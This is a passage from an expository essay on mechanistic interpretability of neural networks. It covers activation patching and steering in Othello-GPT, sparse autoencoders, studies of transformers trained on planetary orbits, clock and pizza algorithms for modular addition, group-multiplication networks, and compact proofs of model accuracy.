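2. Run it on 100 + 60, for which the answer is 47.
3. Repeat the run on 100 + 60, but replace one head's output with the stored output from 100 + 50.
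4. Measure how far the answer moves from 47 towards 37.

Let m be the score for 37 minus the score for 47. The effect of the patch is

(m after patching − m for 100 + 60) / (m for 100 + 50 − m for 100 + 60)

If m were 10 in the first run and −10 in the second, and patching raised the second to 5, the head would account for 15/20, or 75%, of the difference. This result applies only to what differs between the two inputs. A head that carried only the first number would show no effect, because that number is 100 in both runs, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the head does nothing. Researchers now also use patching on protein structure predictors.

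Li and colleagues had no second game that differed from the first in exactly one square, so they edited the activations directly. To flip a disc, they kept the weights fixed and used gradient descent to adjust the activations until the probe reported the altered board B′:

new x = x − α × ∂L/∂x

Here L measures the mismatch between B′ and the board that the probe reads from x, and α sets the step size. They did this for 1,000 positions and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting missed legal moves and predicted illegal moves as errors. Editing reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game could produce, it reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Nothing like these boards appeared in the training data, so the network can't have been recalling familiar positions.

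The edits had to cover several layers. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped a disc at the fifth layer, but the sixth layer flipped it back because the activations at earlier moves still carried the original board. If editing one layer changes nothing, that is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use the information.

With a linear probe, the editing becomes much simpler. *Steering* means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change the output in a predicted way:

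new x = x + αv

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg took v from their probe. Adding the "mine" direction for a square made the opponent's disc there count as the current player's. This left 0.10 errors per position, about as many as the more elaborate method left. Adding the "empty" direction to remove a disc left 0.02 errors per position.

Successful steering shows that a direction can control the output, but not that the network normally relies on exactly that direction. *MetaOthello* (2026) studied transformers trained on more than one variant of the game and steered them with probes made for the wrong variant. This worked nearly as well as the right probe, even for a pair of variants whose probe directions were only moderately similar. A large enough change to the activations may also produce an effect that the network's own activations never would.

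Later work on Othello found information that could be decoded from a network but that the network didn't use. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reviews a study by Hazineh and colleagues, which found a linear representation of the board even in a transformer with one layer and one attention head. But Millière and Buckner report that deeper models use this representation to choose moves and shallow ones don't, a difference that probes alone would not have revealed.

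A model can also use a representation to a greater or lesser degree. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) trained transformers on Rubik's cubes and explicitly trained some of them to predict the state of the cube. In those models, the state was easier to decode and steering succeeded more often, which suggests that their predictions depended more on the represented state.

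Even in Othello-GPT, the internal board gives a faithful but incomplete explanation of the network's behaviour. If the network always worked out the board before the legal moves, the correct board should appear at an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg often found the reverse from about the thirtieth move onwards. They suggest that the network has a simpler way to find legal moves late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Editing the internal board still worked in the endgame, with 0.112 errors per position, so the network seems to use both methods.

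### Finding representations without labels

A probe can look only for something that a researcher has thought to label. That was easy in Othello, because everyone knows what a board is, but the most interesting representations in a scientific model may be ones that nobody has thought of. A *sparse autoencoder* looks for candidates without labels. It is an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations x as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

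x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a direction, each f is zero or a positive number saying how strongly that item is present, and b is a constant. In a common version, training minimises

(size of the error in x)² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The second term penalises using many items at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers then collect the inputs for which one item is strongest, look for what those inputs have in common and name the item. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites work that applied sparse autoencoders to the protein language model ESM-2 and found items that match known binding sites and structural motifs.

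A match like this shows that the information is decodable. It is somewhat more impressive than a successful probe, because the autoencoder was trained without binding-site labels. To show that ESM-2 uses the information, researchers have to remove or add the item and check whether the predictions change as its name implies. The name can also mislead. An item that is strongest at binding sites might really respond to a short string of amino acids that is common there, and would then miss binding sites that lack the string. Posner and colleagues describe a similar problem in models of gene activity, where circuits recovered from attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active together, not which genes regulate which.

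### When a state is wrong

To test whether a state can be wrong, researchers need a case where the state doesn't match the world. Experimenters created such cases in Othello-GPT by editing its activations to describe a board that the moves didn't produce, and the network's predictions followed the edited board. To find errors that the network makes by itself, researchers could collect positions where the decoded board differs from the true one, then check which board the network's predicted moves fit. Moves that are legal only on the decoded board would show that the network represented the board incorrectly and used that representation to predict moves. If the moves fit the true board, the probe may have misread the activations, or the network may not have relied on the squares in question.

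In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues took a network trained on Othello moves and trained it further to output the whole board. The boards it produced were often wrong in places, but they frequently allowed the same legal moves as the true board. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network recovers just enough of the board to work out which moves are legal.

If the network's internal state represents the legal moves rather than the board, it isn't clear that the network made a mistake. The state describes the legal moves accurately, even though it describes the board inaccurately. A researcher who trains a probe to decode the board has already assumed that the state represents the board. Whether the state is wrong depends on what it represents, and the probe's accuracy can't establish that without evidence of how the model uses the state.

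### A model of planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained to predict orbits would also learn the law of force. They simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999.

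They looked for Newton's law by giving the network new tasks and studying how it generalised from a few examples, rather than by using an ordinary probe. They call this method an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to favour one rule over another when both fit the data. In one test, they trained separate copies of the network on 100 datasets of 100 examples each. The labels were simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities that determine an orbit in Newton's theory. A network that worked from those quantities should have given similar answers for similar states, but this one often gave different answers for similar states and similar answers for very different ones.

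In another test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it still predicted the rest badly. They then trained it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and ran symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits the predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and velocities, symbolic regression found Newton's law in all five samples.

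That comparison favours the simple predictor. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so a network given only paths can hardly infer the mass, whereas the predictor was given it. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to vary within a system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses do affect the motion, but the resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/exp(r), was still not Newton's. These checks make it hard to attribute the failure to missing masses alone. All five formulas came from the same trained network, so they probably indicate that no simple law fits its predictions.

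The network could predict so well without Newton's law because different rules can make the same predictions and so have the same loss. Only the architecture and the training procedure can then favor one rule over another. For a single planet and a heavy sun, Newton's law implies Kepler's ellipses, so a network that fits an ellipse to past positions and continues along it predicts the same path as one that calculates the force at each step. Testing on any number of orbits of the same kind can't distinguish the two networks. Their answers differ on a different task, such as predicting the force, or in a different situation, such as a second massive planet passing nearby.

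The same method gave a more mixed result on Othello. Vafa and colleagues assigned boards random labels and checked whether the network gave the same label to different move orders that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.703, and one that started from random weights scored 0.708. Training on moves hadn't made the network more inclined to base its labels on the board. But it did raise accuracy from 75.4% to 95.6% when the new task was to say which colour had more discs. These results don't contradict the editing experiments, which concern how a finished network chooses moves. The inductive bias probe concerns what the network learns next, and a network can use a board to choose moves without drawing on it for every new task.

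### A reply to the orbit study

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues had fed positions to the network, which was to divide each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treat each bin as a separate word. Neighbouring bins started out as unrelated as distant ones, so the network had to learn the layout of space during training. Liu and colleagues probed the released network and found that it had learned this layout only roughly, with an R² of about 0.86. Without accurate positions, it couldn't calculate distances or a force that depends on their square.

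They then trained transformers on plain coordinates in a simpler simulation, adding noise to the past positions during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see:

| Past positions available | Force (R² of probe) | Shape of the ellipse (R² of probe) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

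Liu and colleagues conclude that the network with a short view learned a Newtonian rule and the one with a long view learned a Keplerian rule. The long view also gave more accurate predictions, because fitting an ellipse to many points is less sensitive to noise. Someone who chose the more accurate network would therefore have picked the one further from Newton's law.

The reply shows that the original result isn't a general limit on transformers, but it doesn't show that the original network had learned Newton's law. Its evidence for the two rules comes from linear probes, which show what can be decoded from the networks but not what the networks use. Every sun in this simulation has the same mass, so the planet's position alone fixes the force, and two successive positions fix the whole orbit. Both quantities were therefore available to both networks, and scores of 0.9 may partly reflect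 information already present in the input. A stronger test would be to edit the force inside the short-view network and check whether the planet's predicted path bends accordingly.

Posner and colleagues conclude more broadly from the orbit study that researchers can't extract a mechanism from a network that never learned one, and that makers should encourage networks to learn mechanisms during training. The short-view network is an encouraging example, but Liu and colleagues limited it to two past positions because they already knew that Newton's law needs no more. For a process whose laws are unknown, makers would have to choose such a restriction without knowing what the laws require.

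## Small transformers that learn modular arithmetic

Modular addition is probably the most favourable case for understanding a trained network. Mathematicians understand the task fully, the network has one layer, and a researcher can run it on all 12,769 inputs. Any gaps in understanding this network are likely to be wider for larger models.

### A network that generalised late

Nanda and colleagues' transformer memorised its training examples long before it suddenly became able to add other pairs of numbers. Power and colleagues had reported similar delays in 2022 and called the phenomenon *grokking*.

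In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, grokking depended on *weight decay* and the amount of training data. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps lowering the loss. Without it or a similar restraint, the network never generalised. When trained on 60% of the pairs or more, the network generalised at once, but with 10% or 20% it hadn't generalised even after 40,000 passes. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising more examples takes more weight, while a general method takes the same amount however many there are, so weight decay favours the general method once there are enough examples.

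### Adding angles

The method they found is similar to reading a clock. On a 12-hour clock, three hours after 10 is 1, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started. The network does the same with 113 positions, and it uses several clocks at once. On the clock with frequency k, each unit is k/113 of a full turn, so the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. The computation has four steps:

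1. The first weights turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), and turn b into cos(wb) and sin(wb).
2. Attention and the MLP combine these to get the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
 cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, the last weights compute
 cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)
4. The network adds up the results for all its frequencies, giving each frequency its own weight α:
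 logit(c) ≈ Σ α cos(w(a+b−c))

If c is the right answer, a+b−c is either 0 or 113. The angle is then a whole number of turns, so its cosine is at its maximum, 1. The third step is easy for a network because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that it can store as weights. The second step is harder because it multiplies one activation by another.

Take 100 + 50 at frequency 14, where each unit is about 44.6 degrees. The number 100 sits at 140.2 degrees, with cosine −0.768 and sine 0.640. The number 50 sits at 70.1 degrees, with cosine 0.341 and sine 0.940. The second step gives

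cos = (−0.768 × 0.341) − (0.640 × 0.940) = −0.864
sin = (0.640 × 0.341) + (−0.768 × 0.940) = −0.504

This is the point at 210.3 degrees. The right answer, 37, sits at the same angle and scores 1, but 45 is only 3.2 degrees away and scores cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985. Choosing another frequency wouldn't help, because 113 is prime, so every frequency places all 113 numbers at different points around the circle and the right answer always has a neighbour this close. A gap of 0.0015 is enough to pick the right answer in exact arithmetic, but a small error could make a wrong answer score higher. Training also rewards a large gap, and widening this one would take much larger weights, which weight decay discourages.

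Using several frequencies solves the problem, because numbers that are neighbours on one clock can be far apart on another. The network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all had equal weight, three of the possible answers would score as follows:

| Frequency | 37 (correct) | 45 | 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
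| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 53, so the best wrong answer now gets about half the score of the right one.

### The evidence for this account

Nanda and colleagues looked for waves in the network's weights using a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were noticeable in the weights that encode the inputs, and later parts of the network used five of those six. The weights that turn MLP activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The predicted cosines and sines of w(a+b) explained 93% to 98% of the variance in the activations along those directions. The formula in the fourth step explained 95% of the variance in the scores.

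Ablations showed that the network relied on these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%, which suggests that the rest of the scores was mostly noise. When Nanda and colleagues removed only the ten directions from the MLP's activations, the network did worse than uniform guessing. Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed.

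Nanda and colleagues say that they fully reverse-engineered the algorithm. Their account does well on three of the four tests for understanding. It is short, it matches the activations at several stages, and it correctly predicts which parts a researcher can remove without harm. It does less well on the fourth test, completeness, because it doesn't explain part of the multiplication in the second step. Two of the four attention heads multiply the inputs, at frequencies 35 and 52, and the other two only strengthen the signal, so the MLP must form the products at the other three frequencies. An MLP unit adds up its inputs and replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU, so it has no direct way to multiply. Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 units closely followed a formula containing the right products, and replacing those units with the formula raised the loss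 by only 3%. The formula describes what the units output, but not how they combine to produce it.

### Watching the method form

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could use two measures to find out what was happening during the long delay. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the key frequencies remain in the scores, and it falls as the general method develops. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when the key frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network stops depending on memorised answers.

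The measures divide training into three phases. The network memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 passes. From then until pass 9,400, it gradually built the circular method, while its ordinary loss on both training and test pairs barely changed. From pass 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers, and test performance jumped only then. Regular testing would have shown no progress for about 8,000 passes, even though the method that later made the network accurate was already forming.

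This is a clear case where looking inside a model reveals something its test results don't. But Nanda and colleagues did this analysis in hindsight, using key frequencies taken from the finished network. They also say they couldn't predict when the jump would happen. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) says researchers can't yet explain how training produces these algorithms in as much detail as they can explain the algorithms themselves.

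### A second way to add

Nanda and colleagues also varied the network's size, the prime and the amount of data, and found a version of the same method in every network that generalised. This suggested that transformers do modular addition this way in general. But *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) changed the attention mechanism and found networks that added differently. The paper called the original method the *clock* and the new one the *pizza*.

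Their networks added modulo 59. In some of them, attention gave both numbers the same fixed weight whatever the input, so it couldn't multiply anything. These networks still placed the numbers on circles, but then took the midpoint between a and b:

midpoint = cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoints of 2 and 4 and of 1 and 5 both lie towards 3, and the midpoint of 7 and 11 lies towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 (7 + 11 is 18, or 6 on a clock), and all three midpoints lie on the line between 3 and 9. In general, pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the line identifies their sum. The lines divide the face into slices, hence the name.

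The midpoint's angle is half the angle of the sum, or directly opposite it, so the MLP has to double it. It can do this without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and units of this kind can easily produce absolute values. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The second factor is the clock's score. The first depends on how far apart the two numbers are, which is a problem when they are on opposite sides of the circle, because the midpoint of every such pair is the centre. On the 12-hour face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. A pizza network needs other circles to tell such pairs apart.

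Zhong and colleagues distinguished the methods partly by measuring how sensitive the score is to each input. A midpoint depends equally on both inputs, so in a pizza network the two sensitivities should match. Their similarity was 99% in one network with fixed attention, compared with 33% in a standard transformer. The researchers also cut each network down to a single circle. The fixed-attention network then failed at particular distances between a and b, as the pizza formula predicts, while the standard one did equally well at all distances. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the cut-down fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula about 75%.

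They then varied attention gradually, from completely fixed to completely normal, and the networks switched quite sharply from pizza to clock. The account by Nanda and colleagues still held for the networks they had studied, but it could not be assumed to hold for others that looked much the same and gave the same answers.

The two algorithms didn't account for every network. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that Zhong and colleagues trained passed their test for having any circles, and only 6% to 12% of the networks with two to four layers did. The test was strict, so some of the networks that failed may have been near misses. But others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions. These networks were just as accurate as the rest, and Zhong and colleagues left them unexplained.

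### What the MLP was doing

Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP in a pizza network on every input, so they knew that it doubles the angle. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) argue that running the MLP on every input doesn't explain it, because a list of its outputs is no shorter than the MLP itself. They wanted to know how hundreds of units that only replace negative numbers with zero can together double an angle.

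The answer lies in how the units relate to one another. Each unit has a main frequency and a phase φ, which shifts its wave along. For a given input, it computes ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)], leaving aside the factor that depends on a−b. It then adds to the score for c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The shift on the way out is almost exactly twice the shift on the way in, and the units' phases are spread fairly evenly around the circle. Adding up many such units is therefore close to calculating an area under a curve:

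∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

where φ runs over a full turn. Each unit supplies one thin rectangle, as in the school method for estimating an area. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum of the rectangles differed from the true area by 3% to 5%.

This description can leave out what each unit does, because any evenly spread set of phases would work about as well. But Yip and colleagues could prove only that the error stays below limits of 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, because they don't fully understand how the network places its rectangles. The doubled phases held closely at every key frequency in 78 of the 151 networks they trained. These networks all had fixed attention, so the work doesn't directly explain the MLP in the original network.

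Yip and colleagues also found that the pizza networks' full scores fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. They traced this to a weaker second wave in most units, at twice the main frequency. The second wave adds most to the right answer for pairs on opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza method is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles that compensated in this way, but judged that they played no significant part in the final predictions.

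These networks use the pizza method and correct it so that their scores look like those of the clock method. A researcher who checked only the scores would have named the wrong algorithm, even though the network has only one layer and 59 possible answers.

### Rearranging five items

Numbers under modular addition form a *group*, a set of things that one can combine and undo according to a few rules. The 120 ways to rearrange five items form another group. Combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks on this group and several others to see whether one algorithm would explain all the networks.

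Mathematicians can assign a matrix (a square table of numbers) to every member of a group so that multiplying the matrices for two members gives the matrix for their combination. They call this assignment a *representation* of the group, a different sense of the word from the one used so far. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up the matrices for a and b and multiplies them. In their account, it then scores each answer c by multiplying the result by the matrix for undoing c and adding up the diagonal. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the clock is a special case of this method.

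Their evidence resembled the evidence for the clock. In their main network for five items, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the scores, and using only those two lowered the loss by 70%. Removing the parts of the activations that matched the product of the more important pair of matrices raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55. Networks with different starting weights used different representations. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that networks share a general algorithm but fill in its details somewhat arbitrarily, so studying one network isn't enough to understand the others.

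In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same group and found no sign of matrix multiplication, apart from a trivial case in which the matrices are single numbers. Instead, they found units that sort rearrangements into *cosets*, which here are sets such as "all rearrangements that put item 2 in position 4". In a typical unit, the contributions from the two inputs cancel if and only if the combined rearrangement belongs to a particular coset, so the network can rule out that coset when the unit is active. Enough of these units together rule out all but one rearrangement.

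They tested this account by making changes with surprising effects that it predicts and the matrix account does not. If all that matters is whether the two contributions cancel, reversing the sign of one should ruin the network, but reversing both should do no harm. Average accuracy over 128 networks was 0% with one sign reversed and 100% with both reversed. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value should make the cancellation easier to detect, and the loss fell from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹³.

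Stander and colleagues also explain how Chughtai and colleagues could have obtained their results. A quantity that depends only on cosets automatically looks concentrated on a few representations, so most of the earlier evidence fits both accounts. This includes some of the ablations, because if two accounts describe the same directions in different terms, removing those directions would hurt the model's performance whichever account is correct.

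I find the sign and absolute-value experiments much more persuasive than another high percentage of explained variance would have been.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed, although Stander and colleagues had described the networks as completely reverse-engineered. In the main case, the network's weights contain five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space, and the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues identified move these points around just as a rearrangement moves the five items. The value a unit gets from one input depends on where one of the points goes, which is equivalent to which coset the rearrangement belongs to. So the matrices describe the geometry correctly, but the network never has to multiply them. When Wu and colleagues turned the explanations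 into proofs, their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, whereas the earlier ones gave no useful guarantee.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers still don't share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Without one, researchers have tended to call a network "completely reverse-engineered" once they have answered the questions they thought to ask. Nanda and colleagues asked which quantities the network computes, and Yip and colleagues later asked how its units compute them.

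### One description for many networks

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the networks for modular addition all use the same general algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By 2024, researchers had explained different networks in terms of clocks, pizzas, matrices and cosets, and it seemed that each new kind of network might need its own explanation.

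The exact theorem lets someone identify a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and only one number belongs to both cosets. This doesn't work for 113, because 113 is prime. But a single frequency can still narrow the answer to a set of numbers that lie near one another on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call this set an *approximate coset*. In the sum 100 + 50, frequency 14 leaves 37, 45 and 53 among the likely answers. Frequency 35 rules out 45, and frequency 52 rules out 53.

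On this view, the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out the same plan. The plan also explains why the networks use so few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues prove that, for a modulus n, m randomly chosen frequencies keep every wrong answer more than a fraction δ of the full score below the right one, with probability at least ρ, if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, a gap of 10% and a probability of one half, this comes to 3.9, so four frequencies are enough. With a modulus a hundred times larger, eight would be enough. Nanda and colleagues had found between three and five frequencies in their main network and its four repeats. McCracken and colleagues tested the prediction on transformers and other networks, with prime and non-prime moduli, and found that the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n. The exception is a network with a single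 hidden layer and no trainable encoding of its inputs, which learns every possible frequency.

This is progress because the account lets us predict something about networks that nobody has examined yet, though it does so by leaving out detail. Someone who knows only the general plan can predict how many frequencies a new network will probably use, but not that a pizza network has difficulty with numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Predicting that requires knowing which version of the plan the network follows. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that the plan extends to other groups, including groups of rearrangements, but leave this for others to test.

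### Multiplication and the role of known mathematics

Small transformers grok multiplication modulo 113, as they do addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that earlier researchers who looked for waves in the multiplication networks' weights found all the frequencies at once because they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Several of them had concluded from this result that networks multiply by a different and less comprehensible method than the one they use to add.

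Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113. The power is called the number's *discrete logarithm*, and adding discrete logarithms multiplies the numbers, as with ordinary logarithms. For example, 27 is 3³ and 81 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷, which leaves 40 when divided by 113. A network can therefore multiply by adding positions on a clock, if it arranges the numbers by their logarithms. Nguyen trained a transformer with the same architecture and settings as Nanda and colleagues had used, and compared the two orders:

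| | Usual order | Order by discrete logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Key frequencies in the input weights | 0 | 4 |
| MLP units tuned to one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The network and its weights are the same in both columns. Only the researcher's way of looking at them has changed.

The evidence for the rest of the algorithm is weaker than it was for addition. Nguyen found the right waves in the input weights and the MLP units but reports no ablations. The account of how attention and the MLP combine these waves relies largely on the analogy with the clock. The pattern appeared for all ten primes Nguyen tried, but when networks were trained for the prime 113 from different starting weights, only about 80% showed it. Given the pizza and coset results, it would be premature to call this network fully understood.

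Nguyen also left out zero, which has no discrete logarithm. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* (2026) studies complete multiplication tables for moduli that aren't prime, where many multiplications can't be undone. Modulo 6, for instance, 2 × 1 and 2 × 4 both give 2. The numbers in such a table don't form a group under multiplication, so a single clock can't handle them all. A network may need separate methods for different classes of number and a way to choose between them.

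All these successes relied heavily on existing mathematics. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that modular addition became a standard test case partly because it is so well studied. Stander and colleagues first noticed cosets in plots of activations, but to identify them they searched all 156 subgroups of the rearrangements of five items, which mathematicians had listed long before. They add that the work was difficult even though they had access to every possible input.

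Knowing the mathematics gave researchers terms, such as circles, waves and cosets, that let them describe the networks' methods briefly, but it didn't tell them what those methods were. Zhong and colleagues found the pizza method in trained networks without having seen it described anywhere, and nobody had predicted that an MLP would estimate areas. When researchers lacked the right terms for multiplication, an orderly network looked disorderly. For a task whose mathematics nobody knows, they might be unable to tell a network that has a simple rule from one that doesn't.

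## Explanations that can be turned into proofs

Researchers have sometimes claimed too early that they fully understood a small network. Such mistakes are easy to make because, as *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) points out, researchers judge explanations of networks by ad hoc standards. A stricter test is to use the explanation in a mathematical proof that the network is accurate. If the explanation is good, the proof should take far less computation than running the network on every input.

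### What the proof consists of

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out this test. They start with a trained model M and an input distribution D, which gives the probability of each input. They want to prove that

average accuracy of M over D ≥ b

where b is a number they can calculate from the weights. To do this, they write a program C that reads a model's weights and outputs a number. They also give a short mathematical argument that, for every model with this architecture, C's output never exceeds the true accuracy. Running C on a particular model then gives b, and a record of the run completes the proof. The cost of checking the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations in the run.

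A program that always outputs 0 as a lower bound on a model's accuracy is never wrong and takes almost no compute, but its bound is *vacuous*. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy but takes an enormous amount of compute. A *compact proof* gives a bound close to the true accuracy using a small fraction of that compute.

The program's writer uses the explanation to decide which parts of the weights matter and how to simplify them. The program has to assume worst-case values for everything the explanation leaves out, which Gross and colleagues call *pessimal ablation*. The bound therefore remains true even if a wrong explanation makes it weak. The test measures three of the qualities that make an explanation useful, because an unfaithful or incomplete explanation lowers the bound and a long one increases the computation needed.

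### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one layer, one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

The networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one less, so the largest number dominates the blend that attention sends to the last position. They then output whichever number dominates. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and removing the part of attention that depends on position left accuracy almost unchanged.

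Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies that use different amounts of this explanation. One relies mainly on the fact that attention blends its inputs. Suppose the input is 12, 50, 31, 7. If the network picks 50 whenever 12 is the only distractor before the final 7, and also whenever 31 is the only one, it must pick 50 when both appear, because a blend of two distractors can't favour a wrong answer more than the worse of them does alone. So the program needs to check only combinations of three numbers: the largest, the last and one other. This takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force.

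Strategies that use less compute handle at most two numbers at a time. They rely on the rest of the explanation, such as the fact that numbers well below the largest get very little attention and can share one worst-case estimate.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check three numbers at a time | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Check two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
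| Two at a time, with attention reduced to one pattern and a cheap bound on the rest | 2²¹ | 31.6% |
| Two at a time, with a crude bound on the path that bypasses attention | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers someone would still need to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation were true. The count fell from about a billion for brute force to 16,000 for the three-number strategy, and to between 4,000 and 8,000 for the strategies that needed less computation.

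Overall, strategies that used more understanding gave weaker guarantees, but their proofs were also much shorter, and a shorter description of a network usually loses some detail. Among proofs of similar length, better understanding helped. The explanation treats attention as a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention, and networks that came closer to having only that pattern tended to have better guarantees. This relationship was moderate even for the strategy that showed it most clearly (R² = 0.41).

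The reduction in computation grows with the size of the task. Checking a model that finds the largest of 20 numbers by brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The three-number strategy guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4% in under two minutes.

As a reliabilist could point out, sampling is the better way to measure average accuracy on a known distribution. Testing 10,000 random inputs would measure it to within two percentage points, with 99.9% confidence, without anyone needing to understand the model. The proof adds a guarantee about particular groups of inputs, which still holds if users or an attacker begin to choose inputs that were rare in the tests. In this case, knowing the learned rule justifies claims about untested inputs.

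### How small errors add up

The guarantees in the table fall so sharply because the program uses the worst case for each unexplained part separately, even if those worst cases can't occur together. Suppose one part of a score is k and another is −k, where k depends on the input and lies between 0 and 10. The sum is always 0, but someone who finds the minimum of each part separately gets 0 and −10, and can prove only that the sum is at least −10. Gross and colleagues partly avoided this by moving the average of one part into the other before looking for the minimum. This alone raised the guarantee of the two-number strategy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

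The problem gets worse when errors pass through several stages. For example, a network might handle 100 numbers, each either 1 or −1. According to the explanation, every stage passes them on unchanged. In fact, each stage changes every number by adding or subtracting 1% of each of the 100 numbers, with no pattern to which are added and which are subtracted.

After one stage, each number has picked up 100 errors of size 0.01. If they all point the same way, they add up to 1, which is as large as the number itself. If they are unrelated, most of them cancel and the typical total is √100 × 0.01, or 0.1. The next stage then adds errors to numbers that already contain errors. After L stages:

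largest possible error = 2^L − 1
typical error = √(1.01^L − 1)

| Stages | Largest possible error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.32 |

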